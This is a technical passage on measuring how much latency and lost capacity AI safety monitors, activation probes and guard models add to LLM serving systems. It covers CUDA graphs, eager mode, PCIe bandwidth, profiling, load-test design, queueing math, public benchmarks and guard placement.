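The CPU normally queues kernels without waiting for their results. If a monitor copies a score to the CPU and the program can't continue without it, the CPU has to wait until the GPU finishes the work queued before the copy. The GPU's queue is then empty, so the GPU sits idle until the CPU launches more work. At best, this delay lasts as long as a short copy and one launch. It is much longer if the CPU would otherwise have scheduled the next step while the GPU was working.

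Copying even a small amount of data to the CPU can slow each step. Yu and colleagues tested a debugging feature of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving program, that copies every layer's activations to the CPU at each step and waits for the copies to finish. At one request per second, Qwen3-4B took 9.3 milliseconds per output token with this feature, compared with 4.5 on plain vLLM. For one request, the activations total about 184 kilobytes per step, which a PCIe 5.0 link can carry in about 3 microseconds. Almost all of the 4.8-millisecond difference must therefore come from waiting or from other differences between the two serving programs, but the comparison does not show how much each contributes.

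Extra CPU work can slow a serving program more when the program hides its own CPU work well. SGLang, another open-source serving program, has a scheduler that prepares the next step while the GPU is still running the current one. In *KVGUARD*, Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how extra CPU work affects SGLang and vLLM. KVGuard checks for memory bugs in the KV cache rather than harmful output, but like a CPU-based monitor, it does work on the CPU at every step. It also adds small checks to the GPU kernels.

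On a single H100, KVGuard raised the time per output token (TPOT) of Qwen 2.5 14B by 1% to 4% on vLLM and by 2% to 14% on SGLang. Cheong and colleagues attribute the difference to SGLang's scheduler, which runs SGLang's own CPU work while the GPU is busy, so KVGuard's work adds its full duration to the step. Developers can't assume that a monitor tested on one serving program will have the same overhead on another.

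The model's size mattered even more. Llama 3.2 1B normally took only 1.6 to 1.7 milliseconds per token, and KVGuard made it 1.8 to 3.7 times slower on vLLM. A CPU check that an operator would barely notice on a 14B model could double a small model's response time.

### Why hooks force eager mode

The usual way to read activations in PyTorch is a forward hook, a Python function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen part of the model finishes running. When a server records a CUDA graph, it runs the model's Python code once. Replaying the graph skips that code, as LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) explains, so PyTorch doesn't call the hook. If the hook waits for a copy to the CPU, the server can't record the graph.

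A tool that relies on hooks has to run the server in eager mode, without CUDA graphs. This setting applies to the whole server, so it slows every request, including those that nobody monitors. In vLLM, eager mode also turns off the compiler that merges small operations, so the extra kernel launches are only part of the slowdown.

A monitor that reads only prompts slows the server less if prefill already runs without CUDA graphs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, left out support for CUDA graphs when it collected 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. It did so because the job needed only prefill, according to its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*.

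This exception is shrinking because SGLang now uses graphs for prefill by default. LMSYS tested gpt-oss-120b on four GB300 GPUs with one request at a time, and prefill was 1.70 times faster with graphs than in eager mode. In each mode, prefill time hardly changed over a 32-fold range of prompt lengths, which suggests that kernel launches rather than arithmetic limited the speed.

With SGLang's new graphs, a developer can also mark a function so that recording stops before it and resumes afterwards, which lets ordinary Python run between two graph segments at every replay. A monitor could run in this gap while the rest of the model still runs from graphs. Each gap adds launches and CPU work, so a monitor that reads every layer would bring back much of the overhead that graphs remove.

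### How much eager mode costs

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, isolated the effect of CUDA graphs by running the same model with and without them. The test ran Qwen-2.5-7B directly in PyTorch, rather than through a serving program, with one request and a context of 2,048 tokens. Over ten sessions on H100s, a decode step averaged 14.83 milliseconds without graphs (eager mode) and 11.78 with them, so eager mode added 26%. On an L4, a much slower GPU, eager mode added only 3% to steps that took more than 60 milliseconds.

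Kernel launches explain only part of the H100's slowness in this test. At full memory bandwidth, a step would take about 4.6 milliseconds, so CUDA graphs removed only about 30% of the time above that.

The slowdown was much larger in *ProbeX*, a single-author repository that tests probes on live servers with A100 and H100 GPUs. With one request at a time, eager mode raised TPOT by 194% on vLLM and by 76% on SGLang. The vLLM increase may be larger than Chen's mainly because vLLM is so fast with graphs. If its normal step took about 7 milliseconds, as in Yu and colleagues' measurements, a 194% rise would bring it to about 20 milliseconds, not far above Chen's eager time.

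According to ProbeX's documentation, absolute latencies depend on the host machine but the ratios are reproducible. Chen's data give some reason to doubt the second claim. In three earlier sessions on H100s from the same cloud provider, the eager step took 14.9, 27.3 and 16.0 milliseconds, while the step with CUDA graphs stayed between 11.8 and 12.0. The ratio of eager to graph time ranged from 1.27 to 2.27. Eager mode depends heavily on the CPU, so a result from one machine may not apply to another.

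vLLM-Lens, an open-source plug-in for probes and steering, also uses hooks and, according to ProbeX, forces eager mode. Yet its developers found it only about 20% slower than plain vLLM. They generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B on one GPU and extracted one layer's activations for every token. This was an offline job in which vLLM could fill large batches, and a 30B model has longer steps than an 8B one. Both conditions make the same CPU overhead a smaller share of the total. The 20% figure is a reasonable guide for bulk research jobs, but it says little about the delay for a single user on a small model.

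### Why the slowdown usually shrinks with larger batches

Let H be the CPU time needed to launch a step's kernels and G the GPU time needed to run them. If the CPU can queue work in advance, the two overlap, and an eager step takes about as long as the slower one:

eager step time ≈ max(H, G)

With a graph, the step takes about G, so the relative slowdown from eager mode is

(max(H, G) − G) / G

A larger batch increases G but leaves H almost unchanged, because the model launches nearly the same number of kernels with more data in each. When Vellaisamy and colleagues increased the batch size from 1 to 16 on GPT-2, CPU time rose only from 5.0 to 5.5 milliseconds, while GPU time rose from 1.7 to 15.4 milliseconds. The formula gives a slowdown of about 200% for the single request and zero for the batch of 16.

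In practice, some of the slowdown remains. Chen repeated the comparison on an H100 with a batch of 4 and longer contexts, which also lengthen the GPU's work. Eager mode added 11% at 2,048 tokens and 3.6% at 16,384, but the absolute difference stayed between 1.6 and 2.0 milliseconds. This is probably because each step began only after the previous one had finished, so the GPU always had to wait for the first launches.

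Mixture-of-experts models benefit much less from batching in eager mode, because they split their work into many small kernels. With a batch of four requests, OLMoE-1B/7B launched about 9,300 kernels per decode step, compared with about 850 for Llama-3.2-1B. At 4.7 microseconds each, OLMoE's launches alone take 44 milliseconds per step. With Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, another mixture-of-experts model, the GPU was idle 82% of the time with one request and 73% with 16.

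The slowdown can also grow with load if the CPU work per step grows. KVGuard made Llama 3.2 1B 1.8 times slower on vLLM at 2 requests per second and 3.7 times slower at 24. Part of its check covers every token position that a step uses, so more requests or longer texts mean more work. With prompts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, the slowdown reached 7.6 times on vLLM and 10.8 times on SGLang at 16 requests per second.

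As hardware and software get faster, any fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each step. According to SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4*, an SGLang release that reduced fixed overhead per step raised DeepSeek R1's throughput on B200 GPUs by a factor of 1.79 with four requests in progress and 1.59 with eight. A monitor's percentage overhead may therefore be higher after such an upgrade than it was when measured before.

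### Recording the copy inside the graph

A server can keep CUDA graphs on while using a monitor if it records the monitor's work as part of the graphs. Before the server records them, the developer reserves a buffer at a fixed address in GPU memory and inserts a custom operation at the chosen layer. The operation copies the layer's activations into the buffer without any Python or CPU work. Each replay then repeats the copy along with the rest of the model. The program that reads the buffer must ignore padding rows and finish reading before the next step overwrites the data.

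ProbeX does this for one layer and reports an overhead of about 0% on both vLLM and SGLang with CUDA graphs on. This is plausible, because one extra launch inside a graph takes about 0.02% of a 7-millisecond step (see the table above). The reported overhead covers only the extraction of activations, not the probe's own computation or its interaction with prefix caching.

DMI-Lib, a system by Yu and colleagues, extends the method to many layers and sends the data to the CPU. Its recorded operation copies activations into a ring buffer on the GPU that can hold data from several steps. A separate CPU thread collects the data while the model continues running. The operator can choose which requests to observe at each step. The copy kernel reads that choice from a list in memory, so changing it doesn't require a new graph.

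The first tests of DMI-Lib were offline jobs run with Hugging Face's Transformers library on an H100. They ran three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 500 requests sampled from two collections of real conversations. With seven observation points in every layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% overhead, compared with 34% to 60% for PyTorch hooks that extracted the same data. With one point per layer and two at the end of the model, it added 1.0% to 3.3%.

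The online test sent requests to vLLM at random intervals, at average rates of 1 to 256 per second, and copied every layer's activations to the CPU. DMI-Lib's overhead averaged about 6% at moderate load. For Llama-3.1-8B, time per output token (TPOT) rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. An early version of vLLM Hook, which waits for each copy, made TPOT five to eight times as long at just one request per second. Each DMI-Lib run lasted only 30 seconds and the results are medians, so they provide little evidence about occasional long delays.

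Recording the copy also has smaller side effects. The ring buffer takes up GPU memory, so a 2-gigabyte buffer reduced the largest batch for Qwen3-14B from 124 to 116 in compiled mode. The copy can also prevent the compiler from merging two neighbouring operations. At most observation points the model's output stayed identical to the last bit, but observing the attention queries and keys in BF16 changed it slightly. A developer who needs exact reproducibility should therefore compare outputs as well as speed.

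### When copying exceeds PCIe bandwidth

A ring buffer helps only while the CPU can collect data as fast as the GPU produces it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for each token take 8 kilobytes per layer, or 262 kilobytes for all 32 layers. A server that decodes 64 requests every 7.66 milliseconds, as in the earlier worked example, would send 2.2 gigabytes per second for all layers. Prefill in the same example processes about 31,000 tokens per second and would send 8.1 gigabytes per second. With seven arrays of this size per layer, prefill would send about 57 gigabytes per second, close to the 64 gigabytes per second maximum of a PCIe 5.0 link.

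Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded the link in a prefill-only test. Observing a small set of points slowed the model by 13% to 32%. Observing all 325 points, including the very large tables of attention weights, slowed it by 575% to 726%, not much better than the 807% for PyTorch hooks. A larger buffer delayed the overload but did not prevent it.

Skipping some requests reduced the slowdown from 692% to 56% in another overload test. This may suit research, but a safety monitor that skips requests leaves them unchecked. Reading fewer layers is usually safer. A probe that computes its score on the GPU avoids the problem almost entirely, because it sends a few bytes per token instead of thousands.

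### Finding the cause with a profiler

A profiler records when each CPU call and each GPU kernel starts and ends. An identifier links every kernel to the call that launched it, so a developer can tell whether the GPU was busy or waiting for the CPU. The main causes of a slowdown look different in such a trace:

| Cause | CPU activity | GPU activity |
|---|---|---|
| Extra kernel inside a graph | Still one launch for the whole graph | One more short kernel, with no large gap |
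| Loss of CUDA graphs | Hundreds of separate launches | Similar kernels with gaps between them |
| Waiting for a result | A copy or synchronisation call that lasts until the GPU finishes | Idle until the CPU launches more work |
| Extra CPU work | More Python code between steps | A longer gap between steps |
| Too much data for PCIe | Waits for free buffer space | Continuous copies to the CPU, with kernels waiting |

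Gaps between kernels don't show which part of the CPU's work is slow. To find out, Vellaisamy and colleagues run each kernel separately and record when the operation begins, when the CPU calls the driver and when the kernel starts. If most of the time passes before the driver call, compiling the model or using graphs should help. If the minimum launch time multiplied by the number of kernels accounts for most of the time, merging kernels should help instead.

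Some gaps in GPU activity have causes other than the monitor. In *Herschel*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a deployment at Alibaba where a slow operation in the KV cache service delayed commands and left GPUs idle. They also point out that graph replay hides individual operator calls, so their software identifies each operator from the order of the model's layers. Finding a monitor's kernel inside a graph requires a similar method. A trace from the same server without the monitor makes it easier to find that kernel and to tell which gaps the monitor causes.

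Profiling can distort the result. In Chen's eager-mode test, the profiler lengthened a step on the H100 from 17.0 to 54.4 milliseconds but hardly affected the L4, where the GPU was the bottleneck. Wang and colleagues' profiler raised TPOT by less than 7% while recording, and they typically record for only 30 seconds at a time to avoid continuous overhead. Even a few percent, however, is more than many probes add. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) takes all its timings from runs without the profiler and with CUDA graphs on, and uses separate profiled runs to examine kernels, an approach that also works for safety checks.

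Developers sometimes look for CPU overhead by plotting step time against batch size. *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) interprets a nearly flat line without CUDA graphs as a sign that kernel launches limit speed. In ordinary decode, the line can also be flat because every step reads the same weights. Comparing step times in eager mode and with CUDA graphs at each batch size distinguishes the two explanations.

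The same comparison can separate the causes of a hook-based monitor's slowdown. The developer times the server with CUDA graphs and no monitor, then in eager mode without the monitor, and finally in eager mode with it. The difference between the first two results is the slowdown from losing graphs, and the rest comes from the hook and its copies.

Yu and colleagues similarly separated the causes, using Qwen3-1.7B with a batch of 64. The complete DMI-Lib added 5% to the time of a decode step, about two-thirds of it from transferring data. When they replaced its GPU buffer with Python callbacks, the increase rose to 64%, nearly all of it from slower computation. Hugging Face's built-in extraction kept the computation fast but waited for its copies to finish, which added 11% in decode and 106% in prefill. PyTorch hooks both slowed the computation and waited for copies, which added 117% in decode.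 With a model this small, losing CUDA graphs still slowed decoding noticeably at a batch of 64.

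## Designing the load test

In a load test, a client program sends realistic traffic to the server at increasing rates until the server can no longer meet its latency limits. The tester does this with the safety intervention off (the baseline runs) and on (the guarded runs). The main result is the percentage by which the intervention lowers capacity at a latency target. Choices in the set-up can change that percentage severalfold, and most of the common mistakes make it too low.

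### Start from the fastest baseline

The baseline should be the server the operator would run without the intervention, with CUDA graphs, compilation, prefix caching and speculative decoding turned on wherever production uses them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, writes that most hardware benchmarks still turn such optimisations off.

A slow baseline can hide most of the slowdown an intervention causes. In Chen's test on an H100, a decode step took 11.78 milliseconds with CUDA graphs and 14.83 without them (eager mode). Suppose a hook-based monitor forces eager mode and adds another 0.15 milliseconds. Its overhead is 1% relative to an eager baseline, but 27% relative to the CUDA-graph server the operator would otherwise run.

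Both configurations need the same limit on total GPU memory, or the comparison will leave out the extra memory the guarded server uses. The client should also record when each token reaches the user, because a guard may hold text back after the model has produced it, and the serving program's own timer doesn't include that delay.

### Match the operator's traffic

Chat and agent traffic put very different loads on a safety check. In the two sets of real conversations that Yu and colleagues used, prompts average 211 and 247 tokens, and replies average 549 and 400. AgentX is a public benchmark built from recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*. Agent workloads also vary. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* gives a mean input of about 27,000 tokens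 for its own coding sessions.

Prefix sharing matters as much as prompt length. In the larger collection from which SemiAnalysis chose its sessions, the cache hit rate was 99%. At that rate, the main model would run prefill on only about 1,400 tokens of a 142,016-token prompt. A guard model without its own prefix cache would have to process the whole prompt, about a hundred times as many tokens. A test with short, unrelated prompts would not reveal this difference.

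An operator who can't replay real logs can generate synthetic sessions that resemble them. Georgia Tech Systems for AI Lab (2026) recommends describing agent sessions by their branching structure and by the distributions of token counts, waiting times and shared prefixes, then generating sessions that match. Such sessions are enough to test a check whose computation depends only on the amount of text.

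In a cascade, the content of the prompts determines how often the more compute-intensive second stage runs. Suppose that stage takes 100 milliseconds of GPU time and 1% of production requests trigger it, for an average of 1 millisecond per request. A test with only harmless prompts would put the average near zero, and a test with only attacks might put it at 50 milliseconds. The test prompts should therefore be real text that triggers the second stage about as often as production traffic does.

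### Control the length of the replies

A steered model may write longer or shorter replies, and a guard may stop some replies early. Suppose an intervention adds 4% to the GPU time per token but makes replies 10% shorter. GPU time per request then falls by about 6% (1.04 × 0.90 = 0.936). A tester who reports only requests per second would conclude that the intervention speeds up the server.

The simplest remedy is to set the output lengths in advance. Load generators can make the server ignore the model's end-of-reply token and continue to a set length. NVIDIA's *InferenceX AgentX MVP Benchmark*, a guide to running AgentX, requires this setting because the test would otherwise partly measure when models stop. Giving each request the length of its recorded reply is better than using one length for all requests. Replies of equal length that start together tend to finish together, so a guard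 that reads finished replies would get its work in bursts.

Forcing a model to write past its natural ending produces odd text, which a guard or probe may flag more or less often than usual. It also hides any change in GPU time that steering may cause by making responses longer or shorter. To test guards, probes or steering, the tester should therefore add a second series of runs in which responses end naturally, and report GPU time per token and per request separately.

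### How closed-loop tests hide queueing

In a closed-loop test, a fixed number of simulated users each send a request, wait for the reply and then send the next one. In an open-loop test, requests arrive at a set average rate whether or not the server has finished the earlier ones. Most public services are closer to an open loop, because new users don't know how long the queue is.

The M/M/1 queue, a standard model from queueing theory, shows how much this matters. It has one server, requests that arrive at random, and service times that vary randomly around a mean S. If requests arrive at rate λ, the load is ρ = λS, and the mean response time, including the wait, is

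W = S / (1 − ρ)

At 90% load, the mean response time W is 10 service times. If a safety check makes the service time 5% longer and requests keep arriving at the same rate, the load rises to 94.5% and W rises to 1.05 / 0.055, or about 19 of the original service times. The table gives the same calculation for other loads.

| Load without the check | Mean response time without it | Mean response time with it | Increase |
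|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 S | 1.33 S | 6% |
| 50% | 2.00 S | 2.21 S | 11% |
| 80% | 5.00 S | 6.56 S | 31% |
| 90% | 10.0 S | 19.1 S | 91% |

In a closed-loop test of the same server, the check raises latency by 5% instead of 91%. Ten users each send a new request as soon as they get a reply, so there are always ten requests at the server and the mean response time is again 10 service times. When the check makes each service 5% longer, the mean rises to 10.5 of the original service times. Users then wait longer for each reply and send requests less often, so the queue never grows beyond ten.

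Closed-loop tests also undercount the requests delayed by a stall. If a server that normally receives 100 requests per second freezes for 10 seconds, an open-loop client records about 1,000 delayed requests. A closed-loop client with ten users records ten, which may be too few to affect the 99th-percentile latency.

Unlike an M/M/1 queue, a language-model server processes many requests together, and much of the added latency at high load comes from slower steps rather than waiting. Even so, the formula that Kong and colleagues fitted to vLLM, C1 / (1 − R × C2), has the same form as the M/M/1 formula and is identical to it when both constants equal S. Latency on a real server will therefore also rise steeply near saturation, though the exact figure of 19 won't apply.

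Closed-loop tests are still useful for measuring step time at several batch sizes and fitting the straight line described earlier, because they hold the number of requests in progress nearly constant. They also show lost throughput correctly. In the example with ten users, the server completes 4.8% fewer requests per second.

An agent usually waits for a reply before it sends its next request, as in a closed loop, so AgentX runs a fixed number of agent clients. SemiAnalysis warns that a faster system gets further through its sessions in the same hour, so the mix of requests can vary. A baseline run and a guarded run may therefore process somewhat different requests, especially with few clients. But new agent sessions begin at a rate that the server doesn't control, so an operator who wants to measure waiting times should let sessions arrive in an open loop.

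Some tests mix the two methods by accident. The tool vllm bench serve lets the tester set both an arrival rate and a maximum number of concurrent requests. According to vLLM, if the server can't keep up with this setup, the actual rate may fall below the requested one. When that happens, the test is a closed loop, regardless of the arrival rate the tester reports.

### Why capacity is the main result

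A single latency figure from an open-loop test is also a poor summary, because it depends so much on the load. Capacity at a latency target is much more stable. Solving the M/M/1 formula for the arrival rate gives

λ = 1/S − 1/W

where W is now the longest acceptable mean response time. If the limit is 10 service times, the check lowers capacity by 5.3%. If the limit is 2 service times, the loss is 9.5%, because a strict limit leaves less time for the check. Testers should therefore state the limit beside the result.

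Capacity is also easier to measure precisely, because latency rises so steeply near saturation that a large error in latency causes only a small error in the estimated capacity. In the example with a limit of 10 service times, misjudging latency by 10% changes the estimated capacity by about 1%.

*Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) gives an extreme example of why throughput needs a latency limit. In the results it compares, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system produced 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 concurrent requests, but the 90th-percentile TTFT was 9.2 seconds. With five concurrent requests, the TTFT fell to 0.2 seconds, but the system produced only 804 tokens per second. Recasens and colleagues recommend the highest-throughput setting that stays within the latency limit.

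The tester must then divide capacity by all the GPUs in use, including any that run only the guard. Suppose eight GPUs serve 80 requests per second, and this drops to 79.6 when the operator adds a guard on a ninth GPU. Total throughput falls by only 0.5%, but throughput per GPU falls by 12%, from 10 to 8.84 requests per second. If one guard GPU could serve four such groups, the loss per GPU would be only 3.5%, but the tester can claim that figure only after running the guard at four times the load. Later calculations of extra hardware and money start from the loss per GPU.

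Dividing throughput by the number of GPUs can reverse a ranking of systems. For DeepSeek R1 in MLPerf's server test, NVIDIA lists 2.03 million tokens per second on 288 GB300 GPUs and 1.18 million on 72 of the newer VR200s. Per GPU, that is about 7,000 tokens per second for the GB300 and 16,300 for the VR200.

### Warm up, sweep and alternate

A newly started server is slow while it compiles code and fills its caches, and its batch starts out empty. The tester should discard measurements from this period and from the end of the run, when the last requests finish and the batch shrinks. Artificial Analysis counts only periods in which all simulated agents have been active for at least 30 seconds, and measures for at least 10 minutes at each load. NVIDIA rejects AgentX runs shorter than 15 minutes because they take time to reach a steady state. Chat tests need less warm-up than agent tests because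 their caches and conversations are smaller.

If a guarded run uses the same prompts as the baseline run before it, the server may still have their KV caches and skip most of the prefill, making the guarded run look faster than it should. AgentX adds a unique marker to the start of a session each time it replays that session, which prevents reuse between replays but preserves it within a session. Restarting the server before each run also works but requires a new warm-up. Both configurations should otherwise receive the same prompts at the same arrival times, so that chance variations in traffic affect them equally.

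The tester then sweeps the request rate. Kong and colleagues estimate the highest stable rate from a test with many concurrent requests, then run eight evenly spaced rates between single requests and that maximum. This shows the general shape of the latency curve, but the gaps between rates are about an eighth of the range, far too coarse to detect a 2% loss of capacity. The tester should add several rates close to the latency limit and interpolate to find the rate at which each configuration reaches it.

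The order of runs matters because a server's speed can drift as temperatures change, other jobs start and stop on shared machines, or a cloud provider moves the test to a different host. If all baseline runs come first, any drift looks like an effect of the intervention. Strict alternation reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If the server slows by 0.5% with each run, the order baseline, guarded, baseline, guarded adds 0.5% to the apparent overhead. In the order baseline, guarded, guarded, baseline, a steady drift cancels out.

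For each configuration, the tester should report the median, 90th and 99th percentiles of both time to first token (TTFT) and time per output token (TPOT). A guard that delays only suspicious requests may leave the median unchanged but double the 99th percentile. Estimating the 99th percentile reliably takes many requests. Only about ten requests in a run of 1,000 fall above it, compared with about 90 in a 15-minute run at 10 requests per second.

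Reporting several metrics also reduces the risk that a single one will mislead readers. Lambda, a cloud company, tested an add-on that spreads work more evenly among a model's experts and adds only 0.1% overhead to each decode step. At 12 requests per second, Lambda measured 3.9% higher throughput, a 31% lower 99th-percentile TTFT and a 7.3% higher 99th-percentile TPOT. Nobody could have predicted these changes from the per-step overhead.

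### The smallest overhead a test can detect

Two identical servers rarely give identical results, so a tester needs to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. The tester measures this by repeating the baseline run several times over the same hours as the main test and calculating the standard deviation s of the results. An error bar calculated from the thousands of requests within a single run will be much too small, because those requests all share the same host, temperature and cache state.

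With n baseline runs and n guarded runs, the standard error of the difference is s × √(2/n). A test has an 80% chance of detecting a true overhead δ, at the usual 5% significance level, if δ is at least about 2.8 standard errors:

δ ≈ 2.8 × s × √(2/n), or n ≈ 16 × (s/δ)²

If s is 1%, detecting an overhead of 2% takes about 4 runs of each kind, 1% takes 16, and 0.5% takes 63. Very small tests need a run or two more than the formula gives, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of s.

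Pairing helps when the drift is slow, because neighbouring runs then drift together. The tester runs a baseline and a guarded test back to back and takes the difference. With n pairs, the smallest detectable overhead is about 2.8 × s_d / √n, where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. If s_d is 0.5%, eight pairs can detect an overhead of 0.5%.

Many published overheads for probes are smaller than the drift in throughput of the servers they were measured on. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran unmonitored controls before and after each sweep and saw throughput drift by up to 1.4%, more than twice the 0.6% loss they report for their Iris Cyber Probe on its own GPU. When a measured overhead is below the detection limit, the test supports only an upper bound, such as "less than 1.5%". A developer who needs a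 finer figure can time the probe's work with a profiler and divide it by the step time, then use the load test to rule out a large unexpected loss.

### What public benchmarks provide

Public benchmarks provide workloads and latency limits, but they measure a server as a whole, so the tester has to run them with and without the safety check and compare the results.

MLPerf Inference provides convenient latency targets for a safety test when the operator has none. The benchmark's server test sends requests at random intervals in an open loop, meaning it doesn't wait for earlier requests to finish. For Llama 3.1 8B in version 5.1, NVIDIA gives the interactive limits as a time to first token (TTFT) of 0.5 seconds and 33 tokens per second for each user, or about 30 milliseconds per output token (TPOT). The ordinary server limits are 2 seconds and 10 tokens per second. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf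 Inference v6.1* (2026) covers a newer round, from September 2026.

MLPerf Endpoints, whose version 1.0 appeared in November 2026, runs a system at many levels of concurrency and publishes the whole curve. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* argues that averages mislead because latency grows fast near full utilisation. The workload consists of coding and business agents, and the median context in its longer sessions grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th (NVIDIA, 2026). A guard that rereads the conversation at every turn would therefore do more and more work as a session continued.

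InferenceX, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, includes AgentX as well as older fixed-length tests. Patel and Li (2026), in *Benchmarking Inference Engines on Agentic Workloads*, give the example of a fixed-length test with 1,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. Such a test would make a guard that reads each text once seem to add little overhead, because the main model spends so long on decode. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* defends fixed lengths as a clear measure of low-level speed, and they serve the same purpose for a probe that adds a fixed amount of work to each step.

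AgentX has realistic lengths, pauses and prefix sharing, but three of its simplifications affect safety tests. SemiAnalysis removed short classifier calls from the recordings, including some used for security monitoring. AgentX also replaces the original text with synthetic tokens, so it can't measure how often a guard or probe would raise alarms on real text. Finally, it forces speculative decoding to accept a preset number of draft tokens, so if steering makes the main model reject more of them, AgentX won't show the slowdown.

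Developers building their own test usually start with the tools that come with vLLM or SGLang. Both can set the request rate and use ShareGPT, a collection of real chats. vLLM's tool can also vary how bursty the arrivals are and count the requests that meet stated latency limits. It can read prompts from the tester's own file too, which makes it easy to include flagged text.

The default settings are unsuitable for measuring capacity. With its defaults, vLLM's tool sends 1,000 random prompts at once, with no warm-up, so TTFT mostly reflects each request's place in the queue. The sample script in NVIDIA's *Run benchmarking with trtllm-serve* runs a closed loop at 1 to 256 concurrent requests with only five requests per simulated user, which means five requests in total at the lowest level. Five requests are enough to check that a server works but far too few to detect an overhead of a few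 percent.

| Benchmark or tool | Type of load | What a safety test must add |
|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference, server test | Open loop with latency limits | Guarded runs, flagged prompts |
| MLPerf Endpoints | Closed loop, agent sessions | Guarded runs, an open-loop test |
| InferenceX, fixed lengths | Independent requests of equal length | Realistic lengths and shared prefixes |
| AgentX | Closed loop, agent sessions | Real text, the missing classifier calls, natural draft acceptance |
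| vLLM and SGLang tools | Set by the tester | A stated rate, warm-up, realistic prompts, repeats |

### A sample test plan

This plan is for the earlier worked example, in which an 8B model and a 1B guard share one H100. The estimated overhead was about 8% at a batch size of 64.

1. Set up the baseline with all production optimisations on and the guarded server with the same memory limit. If the guard requires turning an optimisation off, add a third configuration without the guard and without that optimisation.
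2. Replay recorded chats in an open loop with their original reply lengths and shared prefixes, and with the production share of flagged prompts.
3. Set the limits at a 99th-percentile TTFT of 0.5 seconds and a 99th-percentile TPOT of 30 milliseconds, timed at the client.
4. For every run, discard 5 minutes of warm-up and measure for 15.
5. Run each configuration once at six rates, from very light load to saturation, to find its approximate capacity. This takes 4 hours.
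6. Run each configuration at three rates close to its own capacity and interpolate to find where it reaches the first limit. Repeat this eight times in the order baseline, guarded, guarded, baseline. This takes another 16 hours.
7. Calculate the loss of capacity for each of the eight pairs, and report the mean with a 95% confidence interval. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1%, the test can detect a loss of slightly more than 1%.
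8. Repeat a shorter version with natural reply lengths, and report GPU time per token and per request, the share of blocked requests and the number of GPUs.

### Common mistakes

The second column shows whether each mistake makes the reported overhead too low (−) or too high (+).

| Mistake | Error in the reported overhead |
|---|---|
| Running the baseline without CUDA graphs or other production optimisations | − |
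| Sending one request at a time | − for work that grows with the batch, + for a fixed delay per step |
| Measuring latency with a fixed number of users | − |
| Treating the rise in latency near saturation as the loss of capacity | + |
| Leaving the guard's own GPU out of the count | − |
| Timing tokens before the guard releases them | − |
| Reporting only requests per second when replies change length | − if replies get shorter, + if they get longer |
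| Reusing the baseline's prompts while they are still in the cache | − |
| Running the baseline first on a cold server | − |
| Testing a cascade with harmless prompts only | − |
| Testing a cascade mostly with attacks | + |
| Using unrelated prompts when the check disables prefix caching | − |
| Forcing draft acceptance when steering would lower it | − |
| Leaving timed-out requests out of the latency figures | − |
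| Subtracting an engine measurement from a gateway measurement | + |
| Calculating error bars from requests instead of runs | Either sign, with false precision |

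## Measuring guard models and separate classifiers

Published figures for the delay that guard models add range from zero to more than half a second per reply. Much of that spread comes from differences in how much text the guard generates, when it runs and which GPU it uses.

### Labels and explanations

A guard that answers with a single label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", does almost all its work in prefill, the one pass that processes the input text. Arithmetic speed therefore limits a dense guard except on short texts, and batching long texts adds little throughput.

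A guard's prefill time depends mainly on its number of active parameters. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate guards for Uber's customer-facing agents. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, had a median latency of 95 milliseconds, compared with 81 for a dense 3B model and 170 for a dense 8B model.

A guard that writes out its reasoning also needs decode time. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a guard that gives its label first and then explains it. On text, the median time was 65 milliseconds to the label and 653 milliseconds to the end of the explanation. The operator can act on the label immediately, so the user doesn't wait for the explanation, but generating it still occupies the guard's GPU.

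If a guard model writes its reasoning before its label, the user has to wait for both. Avinash and colleagues trained two versions that do this. In all four safety categories, both were worse overall at detecting violations than a version that gives only the label.

A guard model's latency can depend more on the length of its answer than on the model's size. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) measured 744 milliseconds per request for WildGuard, an open 7B guard, on an A100. Avinash and colleagues measured a median of 22 milliseconds for the same model on an H100 with vLLM, but limited its output to two tokens. The first figure is more than thirty times the second, which is too large a gap for the GPUs alone to explain, so most of it probably comes from the shorter answer and the serving software.

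Limiting a guard's output to two tokens can also make it look faster than it is. WildGuard normally answers three questions in words, so the limit probably cuts it off before its verdict. Protect writes its label between tags, and its median time was 26 milliseconds for two tokens but 65 milliseconds for the complete label. The tester should measure the time until the operator's software has a verdict it can act on.

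### Before, alongside, during or after the reply

| Placement | Delay for the user | Work for the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Before generation | The guard's queue and its pass over the prompt | One pass over the prompt |
| Alongside, with the first token held back | Only the time by which the guard finishes after the first token | One pass over the prompt, plus the main model's work on prompts that the guard blocks |
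| In chunks, with the main model pausing | Every check, one after another | Every check, while the paused request's KV cache stays in memory |
| In chunks, with the main model continuing | Writing and checking the first chunk, the last check, and any time by which the guard falls behind | Every check |
| After generation, with the reply held back | The whole generation time plus the guard's pass | One pass over the prompt and reply |
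| After generation, with the reply already streamed | None | One pass over the prompt and reply |

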